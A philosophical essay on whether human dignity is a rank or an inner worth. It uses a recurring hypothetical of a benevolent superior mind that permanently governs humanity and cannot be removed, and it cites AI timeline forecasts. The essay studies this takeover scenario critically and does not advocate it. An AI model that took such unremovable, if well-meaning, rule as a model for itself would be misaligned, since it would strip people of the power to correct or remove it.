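# Human dignity as rank or as inner worth, and what care by a superior mind would do to it

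## Dignity, rank and worth, and the question a superior mind raises

Human dignity is the basic worth or standing that many people believe every human being has. Lawyers and philosophers often treat it as the foundation of human rights, but they disagree about what it is. On some accounts it is a high rank, like a noble title that everyone now holds. On others it is a worth that does not depend on a person's position. The disagreement makes little practical difference while human beings have nobody on earth above them. It would matter much more if a far more capable and well-meaning mind took charge of human affairs, because humanity's dignity might then fall if it is a rank, but might not if it is a worth.

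The caretaker case, an example used throughout, makes the question more definite. Suppose that a superior mind, one that far exceeds the best human minds in every intellectual capacity, runs medicine, the economy and the courts. It means well. People are safe and may say what they like, including that they want to be rid of it, but they cannot remove it. "Superior" here refers only to ability and leaves open whether such a mind would also have higher rank or greater worth. The case leaves out cruelty, neglect and censorship because nobody disputes that these injure people. The remaining question is whether having a good, permanent ruler that is better than they are at everything would itself injure them.

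Nobody knows how near such a mind is. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under half. Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reported an early October Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Of these, 5.9% thought that a system well beyond the best human experts already exists, 20.6% expected one in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25. The sample is small, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters over the previous 18 months had expected slower progress than occurred.

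### Office and honour, or a worth every human has

In Rome, *dignitas* mostly belonged to people who held a rank or office. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, describes it as the honour, privileges and deference due to that position. McCrudden (2008) explains in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* that appointment to public office brought *dignitas*, and that Romans attributed it to senators, emperors, institutions and the state itself. It carried duties, including a duty to behave as the rank required. Teresa Iglesias, whom Waldron quotes, notes that Roman punishments for equal offences varied with the offender's *dignitas*.

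This sense long outlived Rome. In 1690 English lawyers charged a supporter of the deposed James II with plotting to deprive the king and queen of their "royal dignity". The report of a 1737 case describes a doctorate as a dignity, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined dignity as a "rank of elevation". When the French revolutionaries of 1789 declared all citizens equally eligible for all "dignities", they meant public offices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, neither the English word nor its Latin and French relatives had a stable use for a worth that all persons have without earning it until about 1830–1850.

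Scholars disagree about whether Cicero is an ancient exception to the view of dignity as rank. He wrote of the dignity of the human race, and McCrudden reads this as a second, broader Roman sense of dignity that doesn't depend on any particular status. Miriam Griffin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, finds very little support for this reading in Roman texts. Stephen Darwall objects that Cicero was telling humans how to live, for example that sensual pleasure is beneath them, and that this gives nobody a claim against anybody else.

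Whoever is right about the history, Cicero arrived at human dignity by comparing humans with cattle. Every human has this dignity, as in the modern idea, but it still depends on other beings ranking lower. A dignity that everyone has can therefore still be a rank, which one might call species dignity, the standing of humanity as a whole among kinds of beings. So even if dignity is "universal", a newcomer might still be able to disturb it.

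The other family of accounts treats dignity as a worth that humans have in themselves. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, trace this idea mainly to the Christian belief that God made humans in his image and to Kant's view that beings who can give themselves moral rules are ends in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as means. Accounts in this family also disagree with each other, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* describes disputes over both the source of human value and the nature of human status.

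Waldron, who prefers the rank account, suggests telling the two families apart by the response each calls for. We should treasure and protect something valuable, but respect and defer to a person of rank. A well-meaning caretaker could clearly treasure human beings, but it is not obvious what it would mean for a ruler whom nobody can remove to defer to the people it rules.

### The ground of rights and something rights protect

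Human rights law also uses the word "dignity" in two ways. In one, dignity is the reason people have rights at all. In the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), human rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". The preamble to its companion treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, contains the same words.

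Elsewhere in the two covenants, dignity is part of what particular rights protect. Article 10 of the civil and political covenant requires states to treat detainees with respect for their inherent dignity. Article 13 of the economic and social covenant directs education towards the full development of the human personality and "the sense of its dignity". The ban on degrading treatment in Article 7 of the civil and political covenant seems meant to protect dignity too, though the article doesn't use the word.

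Steven Pinker thinks such talk is contradictory because people condemn slavery for taking away a person's dignity and then insist that nothing can take it away. Waldron answers this well with the example of a free man enslaved by mistake. The man still has the legal status of a free man, and that status is what makes his chains wrong. "Dignity" can likewise refer to both a status and a demand that others respect it. Rueda and colleagues similarly conclude that someone who protests at a violation of dignity most likely means that others treated a person as if they had none.

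"Would humanity's dignity fall?" combines two questions. People under the caretaker might lose a standing they used to have, or they might keep it while the caretaker fails to honour it.

Waldron draws an analogy with judges. A ban on contempt of court protects a judge's dignity, as do her gown and a salary that suits the office, but her status also consists in her role, powers and responsibilities. If somebody else took over deciding the cases, she could keep the gown, the salary and the protection from insult, but she would have lost the office. Courteous care by a superior mind could leave people in a similar position, if deciding things matters to human dignity in the way that deciding cases matters to a judge's.

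The caretaker case fits the covenants only in part. People still have freedom of expression, and nothing in the description amounts to degrading treatment. But a ruler nobody can remove is hard to reconcile with Article 25 of the civil and political covenant, which gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections. People may still have their dignity, because a ruler can infringe their rights without changing the status behind those rights. Even so, good intentions and good results would not be enough to satisfy the law as it stands.

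### Rank, inner worth, comparison and incidents

A *rank* is a position in a hierarchy, with the entitlements attached to it. A colonel outranks a captain and can give him orders. *Inner worth* is the value a being has in itself, whatever its position, abilities or treatment. Most people think a newborn baby has inner worth even though it holds no office and can do almost nothing, and that it would matter no less if the people around it neglected it.

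A standing is *comparative* if it depends on who stands above or below, and *non-comparative* otherwise. Being first in a queue is comparative, because if someone is let in at the front, the person who was first becomes second without having moved or done anything wrong. A twenty-year-old's status as a legal adult is non-comparative, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's age.

If human dignity is like being first in the queue, it diminishes as soon as a superior mind exists, even if that mind behaves kindly and never governs anybody. If it is like being of age, the mind's existence alone changes nothing, and any loss has to come from what the caretaker does or from what people can no longer do. Inner worth by definition does not depend on comparison with others. Rank depends on it only in part. A captain's place in the order depends on who else is in it, but his pay and his authority over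 his own company need not shrink when the army creates a new grade of general.

An *incident* of a status is a particular right, duty, power or immunity that belongs to it. For example, being unable to make most contracts is an incident of being a minor. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought a status was just shorthand for a list of incidents. Waldron disagrees and, like Jeremy Bentham, thinks some underlying idea holds the list together. Children cannot make most contracts and their parents have to provide for them, and each rule makes sense in light of the other. Because there is a reason these incidents belong together, the law can add or drop some while the status continues.

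People in the caretaker case have lost at least one incident of citizenship, the power to remove those who govern them. On Austin's view this does little more than shorten the list of incidents, while on Waldron's view one has to ask what the status was for and whether it still makes sense without that power.

### Loose uses of the word

People who write about AI and dignity often don't say which of these things they mean. Rueda and colleagues count six uses of the word in the European Union's AI Act, which treats dignity as both a value and a right but doesn't explicitly define it. Writers have appealed to dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. Rueda and colleagues say the word is sometimes a mere slogan and sometimes stands in for a more concrete reason, such as equality, autonomy or the wrong of treating a person as a thing. They would rather people gave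 the concrete reason.

The problem also arises outside AI. Catholic teaching cites the dignity of the unborn child as a basis for prohibiting abortion, while McCrudden points to American judges who used dignity to justify removing restrictions on abortion. In his view, the word has a minimum core of agreed meaning, but beyond that its meaning varies between jurisdictions.

Rueda and colleagues also argue that AI cannot endanger dignity if dignity is an intrinsic and inviolable worth, and that critics who treat it as a status, which AI can degrade, have to specify the harm. This requirement is useful in the caretaker's case, because someone who says that the caretaker would deprive humanity of its dignity may only mean that people would lose control over their lives. The complaint is then about autonomy, and the word "dignity" adds little.

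The argument has a gap, though, because Rueda and colleagues define status dignity as something only some people have, through aristocratic rank, good manners or merit. Their definition leaves out the high rank that every person holds in Waldron's theory of dignity, and the rank of the human species. All humans would have either kind of rank, and they could conceivably lose it together.

### Less capable, governed, lower in rank, worth less

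Capability, authority, rank and worth are often separate in ordinary life. Patients know less medicine than their surgeon, but she doesn't govern them. A law professor obeys a traffic officer who knows less law than she does. Under an aristocracy, a clever servant ranked below a dull earl. Rescuers who find a general and a private in the water don't think the private's life is worth less. Yet if a mind is far more capable than we are, it is easy to infer that it should govern us, and then that we rank below it and matter less. In the caretaker case, people are by definition less capable and governed, but whether they are also lower in rank or worth less is in dispute.

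Plato would have the less able governed by guardians, who rule because they know best. The American judge Learned Hand, whom Waldron quotes, said that he would not want to live under them. Hand admitted that his own vote settled nothing, but he would miss having some part, at least in theory, in directing public affairs, and the sense of a common venture. He allowed that a sheep in a flock might feel something similar, and called the sheep his brother. His reply works even if the guardians would govern better. But he describes the loss of a satisfaction, and a further argument is needed to show that this is a loss of dignity.

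People have long inferred lower rank from lesser ability. In the traditional great chain of being, stones have less dignity than plants, plants less than beasts, and beasts less than humans, who rank above beasts because they have reason and free will. John Locke drew on the same ideas to argue that humans are equals. He held that because they have similar faculties, none of them exists for another's use in the way that lower creatures exist for ours. This argument protects people from each other but not from a mind with much greater faculties, unless reason works as a threshold, so that any being with enough of it belongs to the top class and extra ability does not raise its rank.

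The philosopher Gregory Vlastos, on whom Waldron draws, compared modern society to a caste society with only one caste, in which people get their standing by birth and keep it for life, whatever their merits. Even a criminal cannot be sentenced to second-class citizenship. If human standing works like that, being outclassed by a superior mind is no reason to lose it. But Vlastos was describing how humans treat one another, and a single caste of humans could still have another caste above it.

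Being governed doesn't by itself lower anyone's rank either. Ministers govern citizens who are their equals, and people accept this description partly because the citizens can vote them out. Without that power, the citizens' position starts to look more like a child's. Locke held that children are born *to* the full state of equality, though not in it, and Waldron compares them to heirs who will inherit a title. The comparison is less comforting for people under the caretaker, who are already adults and have no later stage to grow into. A defender of the arrangement would have to explain how it differs from permanent childhood, perhaps by pointing to everything people are still free to decide for themselves.

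Anyone who believes in inner worth rejects the remaining step, from lower rank to lesser worth, because on that view worth never depended on rank. Waldron allows that people may instead hold their status because of their worth. If so, human beings who kept their worth under a caretaker would still have the basis of their old claim to rank, and anyone who said their rank had fallen would have to explain why.

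## Dignity as one high rank shared by everyone

Waldron set out his version of the rank account in two Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in April 2009. He argues that human dignity is a high rank, of the kind that dukes and countesses used to hold, and that modern law assigns it to every human being. A rank comes with specific entitlements, so we can ask which of them people in the caretaker case would still have. We can also ask who assigns the rank, which is the harder question because the caretaker runs the courts.

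### Starting from law

Waldron treats dignity as an idea that belongs naturally in law, along with status and rights, and asks what moral thinkers could learn from its use there. Other philosophers tend to work out what dignity is as a moral idea first, then see how well lawyers have captured it. Waldron doesn't think a legal idea of dignity needs a matching moral idea as its basis. He borrows Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens, in which freeborn male citizens gave one another an equal right to speak in the assembly, equal votes and the same liability to jury service, without any conviction that they really were equal. They did so because they wanted a kind of political community that they could not have had otherwise. People might recognise one another's dignity in law for a similar reason.

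Waldron supported this approach with a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz that "dignity" seldom comes up in ordinary moral conversation. Michael Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, gave a good counterexample. A friend of his arrived at a British hospital for cancer treatment and could hardly get through the door because photographers were fighting over a shot of a dying celebrity. She shouted at them, "For God's sake! Give her some dignity!" According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Waldron later conceded that he had gone too far. The concession doesn't undermine his theory, which requires only that law be a good place to study dignity.

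Waldron next treats dignity as a status and human rights as its incidents. He contrasts this with treating dignity as a goal that rights help people to reach. The philosopher James Griffin, for example, locates dignity in people's ability to choose what to make of their lives, and sometimes writes as if rights were means to that end. On this view, people have a right to welfare because they can't exercise the ability when they are hungry. A well-meaning caretaker that could reach the goal more reliably without rights would then have a reason to drop them, whereas if rights are parts of a status, dropping them takes away part of the status however well everything turns out.

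Waldron has a high status in mind. He wants to explain why people associate dignity with an upright, composed bearing, and he thinks noble rank explains this better than Kant's idea of a worth beyond price. Noble rank also carried duties. According to McJunkin's *Rank Among Equals* (2015), Waldron thinks people have an obligation to keep up the elevated status they have as human beings.

### Making everyone noble

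Waldron hypothesizes that we now try to give every human being something of the standing that nobles used to have. The legal scholar James Whitman calls this process "leveling up". The model is Vlastos's society with a single caste, which Vlastos expected to puzzle anyone who graded people purely by their skills and deeds. Waldron adds that the caste is very high, so every man is a Brahmin.

This changes how we see some familiar rights. Striking a prince was once a kind of sacrilege, and Waldron suggests that we think of an assault on anyone the same way. The saying that an Englishman's home is his castle means that the tenant of a small flat has as strong a claim against intruders as a lord in his fortress. In the age of chivalry, captors might treat a knight with dignity but abuse common soldiers and probably slaughter them. The Geneva Conventions now ban humiliating and degrading treatment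 of ordinary prisoners too, although Waldron thinks that American detention practices in the War on Terror came frighteningly close to reducing everyone to the low status that common soldiers once had.

In 1606 officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in Cheapside, touched her with their mace and arrested her over a debt of £1,000. They held her for seven or eight days, until she paid. The Star Chamber found the arrest unlawful because of her dignity and because it presumed that a countess had enough land for the creditor to seize instead. It punished the creditor and the officers. A commoner had no such protection, but Waldron points out that every debtor today has the countess's immunity. In another case reported that year, a man had called the Earl of Lincoln "a base earl, and a paltry lord". The judges disagreed about whether the earl could sue, but two of them thought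 that such words would support a claim by a nobleman, though not by a commoner. Waldron sees modern laws against hate speech as a democratic version of the earl's protection.

Some privileges cannot go to everyone. Nobody would want to extend the *droit du seigneur*, a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenants' brides. Other privileges change as they spread, such as the right a nobleman might claim to be consulted in great affairs of state. When tens of millions of people have the same right, it becomes an ordinary vote, which some of them will call meaningless. Waldron quotes Benjamin Constant, who complained two centuries ago that the modern voter is lost in the multitude and almost never sees any effect of his own will. Waldron still thinks the vote matters, because it entitles each person, as a peer of the realm, to a say in public affairs.

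But the vote differs from the other examples because each person's influence over a decision shrinks as more people share it, a difference Waldron doesn't dwell on. Protecting one person from assault or debtors' prison doesn't make anyone else less safe. Ordinary people have therefore received the nobles' protections more or less intact, but each has only a tiny share of the nobles' power.

Rosen adds that the way everyone is now treated does not always come from how people of high rank were once treated. He called Waldron "Jeremy" throughout his comments and assumed that nobody would find it disrespectful, but superiors once called their inferiors by their first names and would not have tolerated the same in return.

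Children and people with profound disabilities are a difficulty for any account on which dignity is something people exercise. Pope John Paul II objected in 1995 to the idea that personal dignity depends on being able to communicate explicitly, because that idea leaves no place for the unborn or the dying. Waldron follows Locke in treating children as heirs to their rank, so they don't need a separate kind of dignity until they can exercise it. This works for most children, but less well for someone who will never be able to exercise the rank. Rosen complains that he couldn't find out from Waldron's lectures whether "everyone" includes embryos or people in a persistent vegetative state.

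### Rules that people apply to themselves

In the second lecture, Waldron argues that governing people by law is itself a way of respecting their dignity, whatever the laws are about. He builds on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by secret or retroactive laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, insults them as responsible agents.

Most law works without an official standing by, as when a driver sees a speed limit and slows down. Unlike cattle moved with a prod, she has to understand the rule, realise that it applies to her and control herself. Often she also has to use her judgment. If the rule is to drive at a reasonable speed in fog, she has to work out what is reasonable, as a judge would if the matter came to court. Waldron concludes that ordinary people sometimes have the dignity of judges.

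When people disagree about how a rule applies, a court has to hear both sides and give reasons that respond to what they said. Officials don't do this when deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. The parties can also argue about what the law is, for instance by showing that their reading fits better with the rest of the law. Many people would argue their case badly, so they have lawyers. David Luban, whom Waldron quotes, compares a lawyer in court to an interpreter for someone who doesn't speak English. In the past, some people had none of these rights. Athenian courts, for example, required slaves to give evidence under torture. Waldron calls the status that everyone now shares "legal citizenship".

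Officials acting under the law also lock people up and sometimes kill them. Waldron thinks this makes the commitment to dignity all the more important. In his view, police and courts may force people to do things, but they may not rule by terror or break anyone's will, and a prisoner should be able to serve a sentence upright and self-possessed. He admits that real systems fall well short, and mentions American judges who can have misbehaving defendants electrically shocked. He thinks officials' own procedures still implicitly commit them to respecting dignity, even when they violate that commitment.

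The other two commentators approved of this part of the lectures. McJunkin reports that the law professor Don Herzog was "wholly in agreement" that expecting self-command of people ascribes dignity to them, and that the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock was "especially struck" by the idea. Dimock did question whether law is dignity's natural home, since the concept takes a different shape in each of its many settings. McJunkin himself doubts the argument, partly because he thinks self-application closely resembles Kant's view that people give themselves laws, and Waldron was supposed to do without moral theories of that kind. He also asks why self-restraint should count as dignity and not as discipline in Michel Foucault's sense, in which people who know they are visible to someone take over controlling themselves. This objection would be hard to dismiss if people were watched by a mind that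 saw everything they did.

### A high rank with nobody beneath it

If everyone has the same high rank, it is not obvious what makes it high. In W. S. Gilbert's comic opera *The Gondoliers*, the Grand Inquisitor sings that "When everybody's somebody, nobody's anybody", and Rosen quotes the line as a fair statement of the problem. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same problem for Waldron's own argument. Waldron objects to the Kantian account of dignity as worth beyond price because status involves higher and lower and such worth does not. But if status must involve higher and lower, a society with a single status seems to have none at all, and Waldron would have shown that dignity, taken literally, no longer belongs to anyone.

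Rosen sides with Waldron on this. Giving everyone the top rank would be absurd if rank were only a matter of being above somebody, but it also consisted of particular ways of treating people, and it is an open question which of these can be extended to everyone. For example, the Countess of Rutland could be exempt from prison for debt without other debtors being imprisoned. But she could hardly have gone in to dinner ahead of everyone if everyone had the same right. Rosen notes that much of the behaviour that went with high status was other people's deference and submission.

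A rank is high only by comparison, but the comparison can be with positions that nobody occupies any more. Waldron describes the modern status as closer to an earl's than a peasant's, and closer to a free man's than a slave's. According to McJunkin, Waldron needs the old hierarchy because he claims that everyone now has the dignity that went with its highest level. A superior mind would not turn anybody into a serf merely by existing, so this comparison would still hold, though it might matter in other ways that the old top level was no longer the top.

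Other critics question the history. History News Network's *Dignity’s Due*, an extract from a review of Waldron's book in *The Nation*, objects that for most of the period since 1776 the concept of dignity served to raise some people above others. Waldron could accept this, since his story begins with unequal dignity. Rosen gives an example that is harder for Waldron to accommodate, because it treats dignity as part of subordination. Pope Leo XIII wrote in 1880 that a wife must obey her husband, as a companion and not a servant, so that her obedience would lack neither honour nor dignity. Rosen also points to the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam of 1990, which says that women have equal dignity but conspicuously doesn't say that they have equal rights. So finding the word "dignity" in a constitution does not show that its drafters meant Waldron's high rank. A caretaker could likewise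 tell people sincerely that there was dignity in obeying it.

Rosen also doubts that dignity of this kind could be the foundation of all human rights. Insult and degradation are failures to express respect for someone's status. Torture is degrading too, but even if the torturer showed no contempt, it would still violate the victim's rights because of the extreme pain and the loss of self-control. Rosen says the worst thing the Nazis did to the Jews was to murder them, which was worse than humiliating them in cattle trucks. This seems too narrow a reading of Waldron, who says that protection from insult is only part of the status, just as protection from contempt of court is only part of a judge's status. But Rosen's argument does show that a ruler who never insulted anyone could still seriously wrong people.

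### What people under the caretaker would keep

People in the caretaker case keep their protection against assault, and a well-meaning caretaker has no reason to humiliate prisoners or jail debtors. But their homes are still their castles only if the caretaker needs someone else's permission to enter. If it alone decides when to search a house, only its restraint protects people from unwelcome visits, even if none ever happen.

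They lose more when it comes to power. They can say what they think about public affairs, and the caretaker may well listen. The nobleman had a similar position, since he could expect the king to consult him but could not vote the king out. Someone who took the comparison with nobles literally could say that people under the caretaker had kept their peerage. But Waldron asks for more. He says the modern status is more like that of someone who issues commands than someone who obeys them, and that each person has to make room for the claims of others because they are peers. The caretaker is not a peer, and people cannot make it yield to their claims.

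People might at least go on applying the law to themselves. In *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, a draft of the second lecture, Waldron quotes the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks on why officials don't decide every case. People apply almost all of the law of contract, property and crime to their own conduct. But divorce and adoption need an official decision each time, and officials typically take over where accuracy matters a great deal. Hart and Sacks thought that relying on official decisions had drastic drawbacks, because it restricts private freedom and burdens the administration.

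The burden would be trivial for a superior mind. It could tell every driver the right speed for the fog, or set the car's speed itself, and it would be right more often than the drivers are. The loss of freedom would be the only reason left to let people judge for themselves, and a caretaker concerned above all with safety might not give that much weight.

The courts could still hold hearings. But a litigant would need an advocate who could keep up with the judge, presumably another superior mind, and would herself need to understand the reasons for the decision. If the law became so intricate that only the caretaker understood how it fitted together, people might get better judgments than they do now but be unable to argue back.

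Waldron also distinguishes between two kinds of legal status. A *condition-status*, such as being a minor, a bankrupt or a soldier, arises from circumstances that could befall anyone and need not last. A *sortal-status*, such as being a slave or a noble, was permanent and rested on the idea that there are different sorts of person. He thinks modern law has almost entirely given up sortal-statuses for human beings. But the caretaker's rule is permanent, and no court will release people from it. Their position looks like a sortal-status that the whole species shares. This is consistent with Waldron's theory as stated, which rules out only different kinds of *human* person. If the caretaker counted as a person, though, the law would once again distinguish between a kind of person that rules and a kind that doesn't.

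### Who writes the law

So far the caretaker has been applying laws that people made. Suppose it can also change them, as a judge with the final say on what they mean already can to some extent.

McJunkin thinks Waldron's view has a problem even if there is no superior mind. If dignity is just a status that the law confers, the human rights that depend on it are social constructs. McJunkin cites *United States v. Windsor*, the 2013 decision in which the US Supreme Court described the equal dignity of same-sex marriages as "conferred by the States". A state can presumably take back what it confers. Rosen raises the same worry when he asks who we are to decide that everyone is equal, and why our choice should bind anybody, though he doubts that Waldron means anything so simple. Meir Dan-Cohen, who edited the book of Waldron's lectures, distinguishes cheering the spread of dignity from arguing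 for it.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) examines legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Legal systems treat human beings as persons simply because they are human, and states have added others, including companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so at present. With superintelligence, the question might become whether it recognises us. He doubts that humanity would still "control the pen" and decide who counts as a legal person, because licensing, liability and sanctions all presuppose a state able to enforce them.

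A superior lawmaker could reason about human beings as courts have reasoned about chimpanzees. Chesterman describes the litigation over two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, whose lawyers sought writs of habeas corpus for them. The courts accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused to treat them as persons, because they held that rights come with reciprocal duties under a social contract. Critics replied that infants and comatose patients have no such duties either but are still persons. The same reply would apply to a superior mind that denied personhood to humans for this reason.

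A well-meaning caretaker seems more likely to follow the gentler precedent of the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which is a legal person with human guardians. Chesterman calls arrangements of this sort a fiction designed "to safeguard rather than empower". People could have the same kind of legal personality, with excellent protections that nobody ever violated. But this wouldn't be the high rank Waldron describes, because that rank belongs to people who speak for themselves.

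Chesterman also observes that the circle of legal persons has rarely shrunk. This is some comfort, but human beings decided who belonged in it, and those left out often got in through political struggle. People under a caretaker could still protest but could not remove it if it ignored them.

Waldron has a partial answer. If ruling by law means publishing rules that people can follow, giving them hearings and answering their arguments, then a caretaker who takes away that much of their dignity is no longer ruling by law. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman disputes even this because he thinks laws can guide people's actions without expressing any commitment to dignity. Waldron's answer is also limited to what ruling by law involves. A mind that could keep everyone safe and prosperous by other means might not use law, and his argument gives it no reason to.

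Arendt's Athenians also differed from people under such a caretaker in having made one another equals. If the caretaker left every human right unchanged in law, people would have the same entitlements as before, but they would hold them by its grant. That is normal for a rank. Kings created dukes, and the dukes were no less noble for it. Robert Burns, whom Waldron quotes in support of dignity for ordinary people, thought little of nobility granted by a ruler. He wrote that "a prince can mak a belted knight," but that an honest man is above the prince's power.

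Burns based the honest man's rank on his good sense and worth, which no prince can give or take away. That will appeal to anyone who worries about a caretaker that controls the law, but it makes legal rank depend on worth. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Waldron dismissed this possibility too quickly. *Recognition respect*, in Darwall's sense, means giving proper weight in one's decisions to some fact about a person, and the reviewer suggests that this fact could be the person's inner worth. The caretaker would then owe people respect whatever laws it made.

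## Dignity as the standing of the highest species on earth

George Kateb, a political theorist at Princeton, argues in *Human Dignity* (2011) that every person shares in the high standing of the human species, which he thinks is superior to every other species on earth. He bases this standing on human abilities such as speech. A ruler that controls the law could revoke a legal rank, but it could not take this standing away by decree, because people would still have those abilities. The arrival of something superior to humanity might take it away.

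### Equal status and superior stature

Kateb divides human dignity into *status*, the equal standing of individuals towards one another, and *stature*, the dignity of the human species, which he considers superior to other species. In his summary of the book for *The Montréal Review*, he admits that the two sometimes conflict, because what once raised the species degraded the masses. For instance, a palace built by forced labour shows what human beings can do, but building it humiliated many of the labourers.

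He thinks uniqueness is common to both parts, since each person is unique and humanity is unique among species. But he concludes that humanity is superior to other species, while no individual is superior to another. Something besides uniqueness has to explain the difference.

Kateb traces humanity's standing to language. He argues that language gives people a mental life that biology cannot fully explain, which makes them partly free from natural causes. This freedom makes them creative and unpredictable, and they build a second, artificial world alongside the natural one. He considers other animals wholly natural, and concludes that humanity is the highest species simply because it is the only one partly outside nature.

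Remy Debes (2011) reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He admired its boldness but thought Kateb relied on armchair reasoning for much of this. For example, Kateb doubts that the word "emotion" can mean exactly the same for animals as for people, partly because we have no access to an animal's inner life. Debes points out that Kateb also thinks no one can directly enter another person's perspective. By that reasoning, the word would not mean exactly the same for any two people either. The same reply could be made to people who doubt that a machine has an inner life.

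Kateb calls dignity an "existential" rather than a moral value. For him, morality is about suffering, while dignity is about recognising what people are. *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity*, in the *Jewish Review of Books*, gives his example of a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are unmolested and made content by drugs. Kateb would not call it immoral, but he thinks it would be deeply flawed. Pabubung (2023), in *An Inquiry into Human Dignity According to George Kateb*, describes what Kateb calls painless oppression, in which rulers watch or manipulate people who may even feel grateful to them.

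Kateb says his main opponents are thinkers rather than tyrants. They side with the people but believe that absolute individual rights serve them badly. A well-meaning superior mind, such as the caretaker, could easily think the same. Kateb could object to its rule even if nobody suffered. His objection would not depend on the superiority of the human species, because he could also make it against a committee of kindly human beings. His account doesn't fit the caretaker case perfectly, since many victims of painless oppression don't realise what they have lost, while people under the caretaker know that they cannot remove it and may say so.

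### The highest species "so far"

Kateb describes humanity as "the highest species on earth – so far". The phrase "so far" implies that something might overtake us, but not what would then happen to our dignity. Neither Debes nor the Jewish Review of Books reports any discussion of superior beings in the book, and the phrase alone is weak evidence that Kateb had a settled view about them.

In the summary he comes closer to the question. He says that human beings can be the stewards of nature, which means preserving what they can of it on earth, finding out the truth about the universe, and admiring it. He says only the human mind can do these things, but his argument depends on an assumption, adopted "for the time being", that ours is the only mind in the universe or that any others are inaccessible to us and we to them. He therefore doesn't say whether a better mind would lower humanity's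 stature.

The caretaker does not fit this assumption, because it lives on earth and talks to people. It could presumably protect forests and do physics better than people can. If it could also wonder at what it found, no part of stewardship would belong to humans alone. Kateb says that if humanity died out, it would not matter that the universe existed, unless another kind of mind someday came into being. So by his reasoning, another mind could do for the universe what he thinks only ours does now.

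People could still look after nature and marvel at it. According to Debes, Kateb thinks our reason to do so is gratitude, and gratitude is no less fitting when somebody else is grateful too. But Kateb also claims that humanity's contribution is indispensable, and it would no longer be.

In a sentence Debes quotes, Kateb states his core idea and calls humanity "the greatest type of beings". A superior mind could be a greater type of being without being a species, so a defender of Kateb, who might reply that a machine isn't a species and we would still be the highest one, would not have answered the problem. Our stature would also mean little if we kept it only because the machine wasn't a species.

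### Being unique and being highest

"Humans are unique" and "humans are the highest" are separate claims, and a superior mind would affect them differently. It would refute the claim that humans have the greatest intellectual ability on earth. But Kateb bases humanity's rank on its partial freedom from nature, not on its intelligence. He could insist that a computer only follows physical causes and so remains below us, though many philosophers would answer that brains follow physical causes too. And if the non-natural part of humanity is "mental, hence artificial", as Kateb says, then an artificial mind that uses language seems at least as far from nature as we are.

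The claim that humans are the *only* beings partly outside nature would be even easier to refute. A machine of ordinary human ability would be enough, if it had language and the freedom that Kateb thinks comes with it.

Humans would still be unique in other ways. A superior mind would not have had a human childhood or a human body, and humanity would be the species that built it. Kateb treats great human achievements as evidence of the species' stature, and building a superior mind would be a very great achievement. But every species is unique in some way, so uniqueness supports dignity only if the thing that makes humans different is valuable. The blue whale is the largest animal known to have lived, and we don't rank it above humans for that.

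Debes thinks Kateb needed to show only that humanity is distinctive, not that it is superior. A superior mind would threaten this more modest claim less, but the claim still leaves open why being distinctive matters. Suppose the valuable thing is freedom. If a person's freedom is valuable in itself, it stays valuable when another free being appears, and its rarity never mattered. If its value disappears at that point, people valued being the only ones who had it.

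Bostrom (2008) points out in *Dignity and Enhancement* that identical twins are genetically less unique than other people, but we don't think of either twin as the victim of a serious misfortune. He concludes that twins lose no significant dignity by being less unique, or that losing some dignity in this way is no great misfortune, or both. He finds a significant loss more plausible if somebody made millions of near-identical copies of one person. A single superior mind that could also talk and choose would be much more like a second twin than like a million copies.

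A philosopher who blogs as wsuphilosopher (2012) tested Kateb's definition of dignity by imagining a species of hominid that was cleverer and morally better than us. The blogger expected to keep their self-respect, as people do when they have done a job well that others could have done better, but thought that claiming dignity might begin to seem presumptuous. A commenter instead expected people to respect themselves less but go on respecting others. Experiments on how people react to rival machines are better evidence than these intuitions of how people would feel, though not of whether those feelings would be justified.

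### If being higher permits use

In his argument for human equality, Locke assumes that "the inferior ranks of creatures" exist for our use. If animals' lower rank makes it permissible to use them, it would also be permissible for a being that ranks above us by the same measure to use us. Such a being could do so without cruelty, by correctly applying our own moral principles.

Locke's theology offers a reason to deny that a superior mind could use us as we use animals. He thought that God made human beings and owns them, and that God gave them the use of the animals. A higher being would therefore need God's permission to use a lower one. A superior mind could not show that it had this permission, and as a product of human work it would have a weaker claim to own us than we had to own it. But this argument depends on theology, and Kateb wants a purely secular defence of dignity.

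Kateb has an answer, because he thinks our stature should lead us to serve nature rather than exploit it. A superior mind that agreed with him would look after human beings, as the caretaker already does. Debes describes Kateb's steward as treating nature "as if it deserved to know, if only it could" that someone was serving it. If the caretaker treated people as a steward treats a forest, they would be safe and well tended, but it would not consult them, just as the steward doesn't consult the trees. People can object to this, as trees cannot, but then their protection comes from being able to speak for themselves and not from their rank among species.

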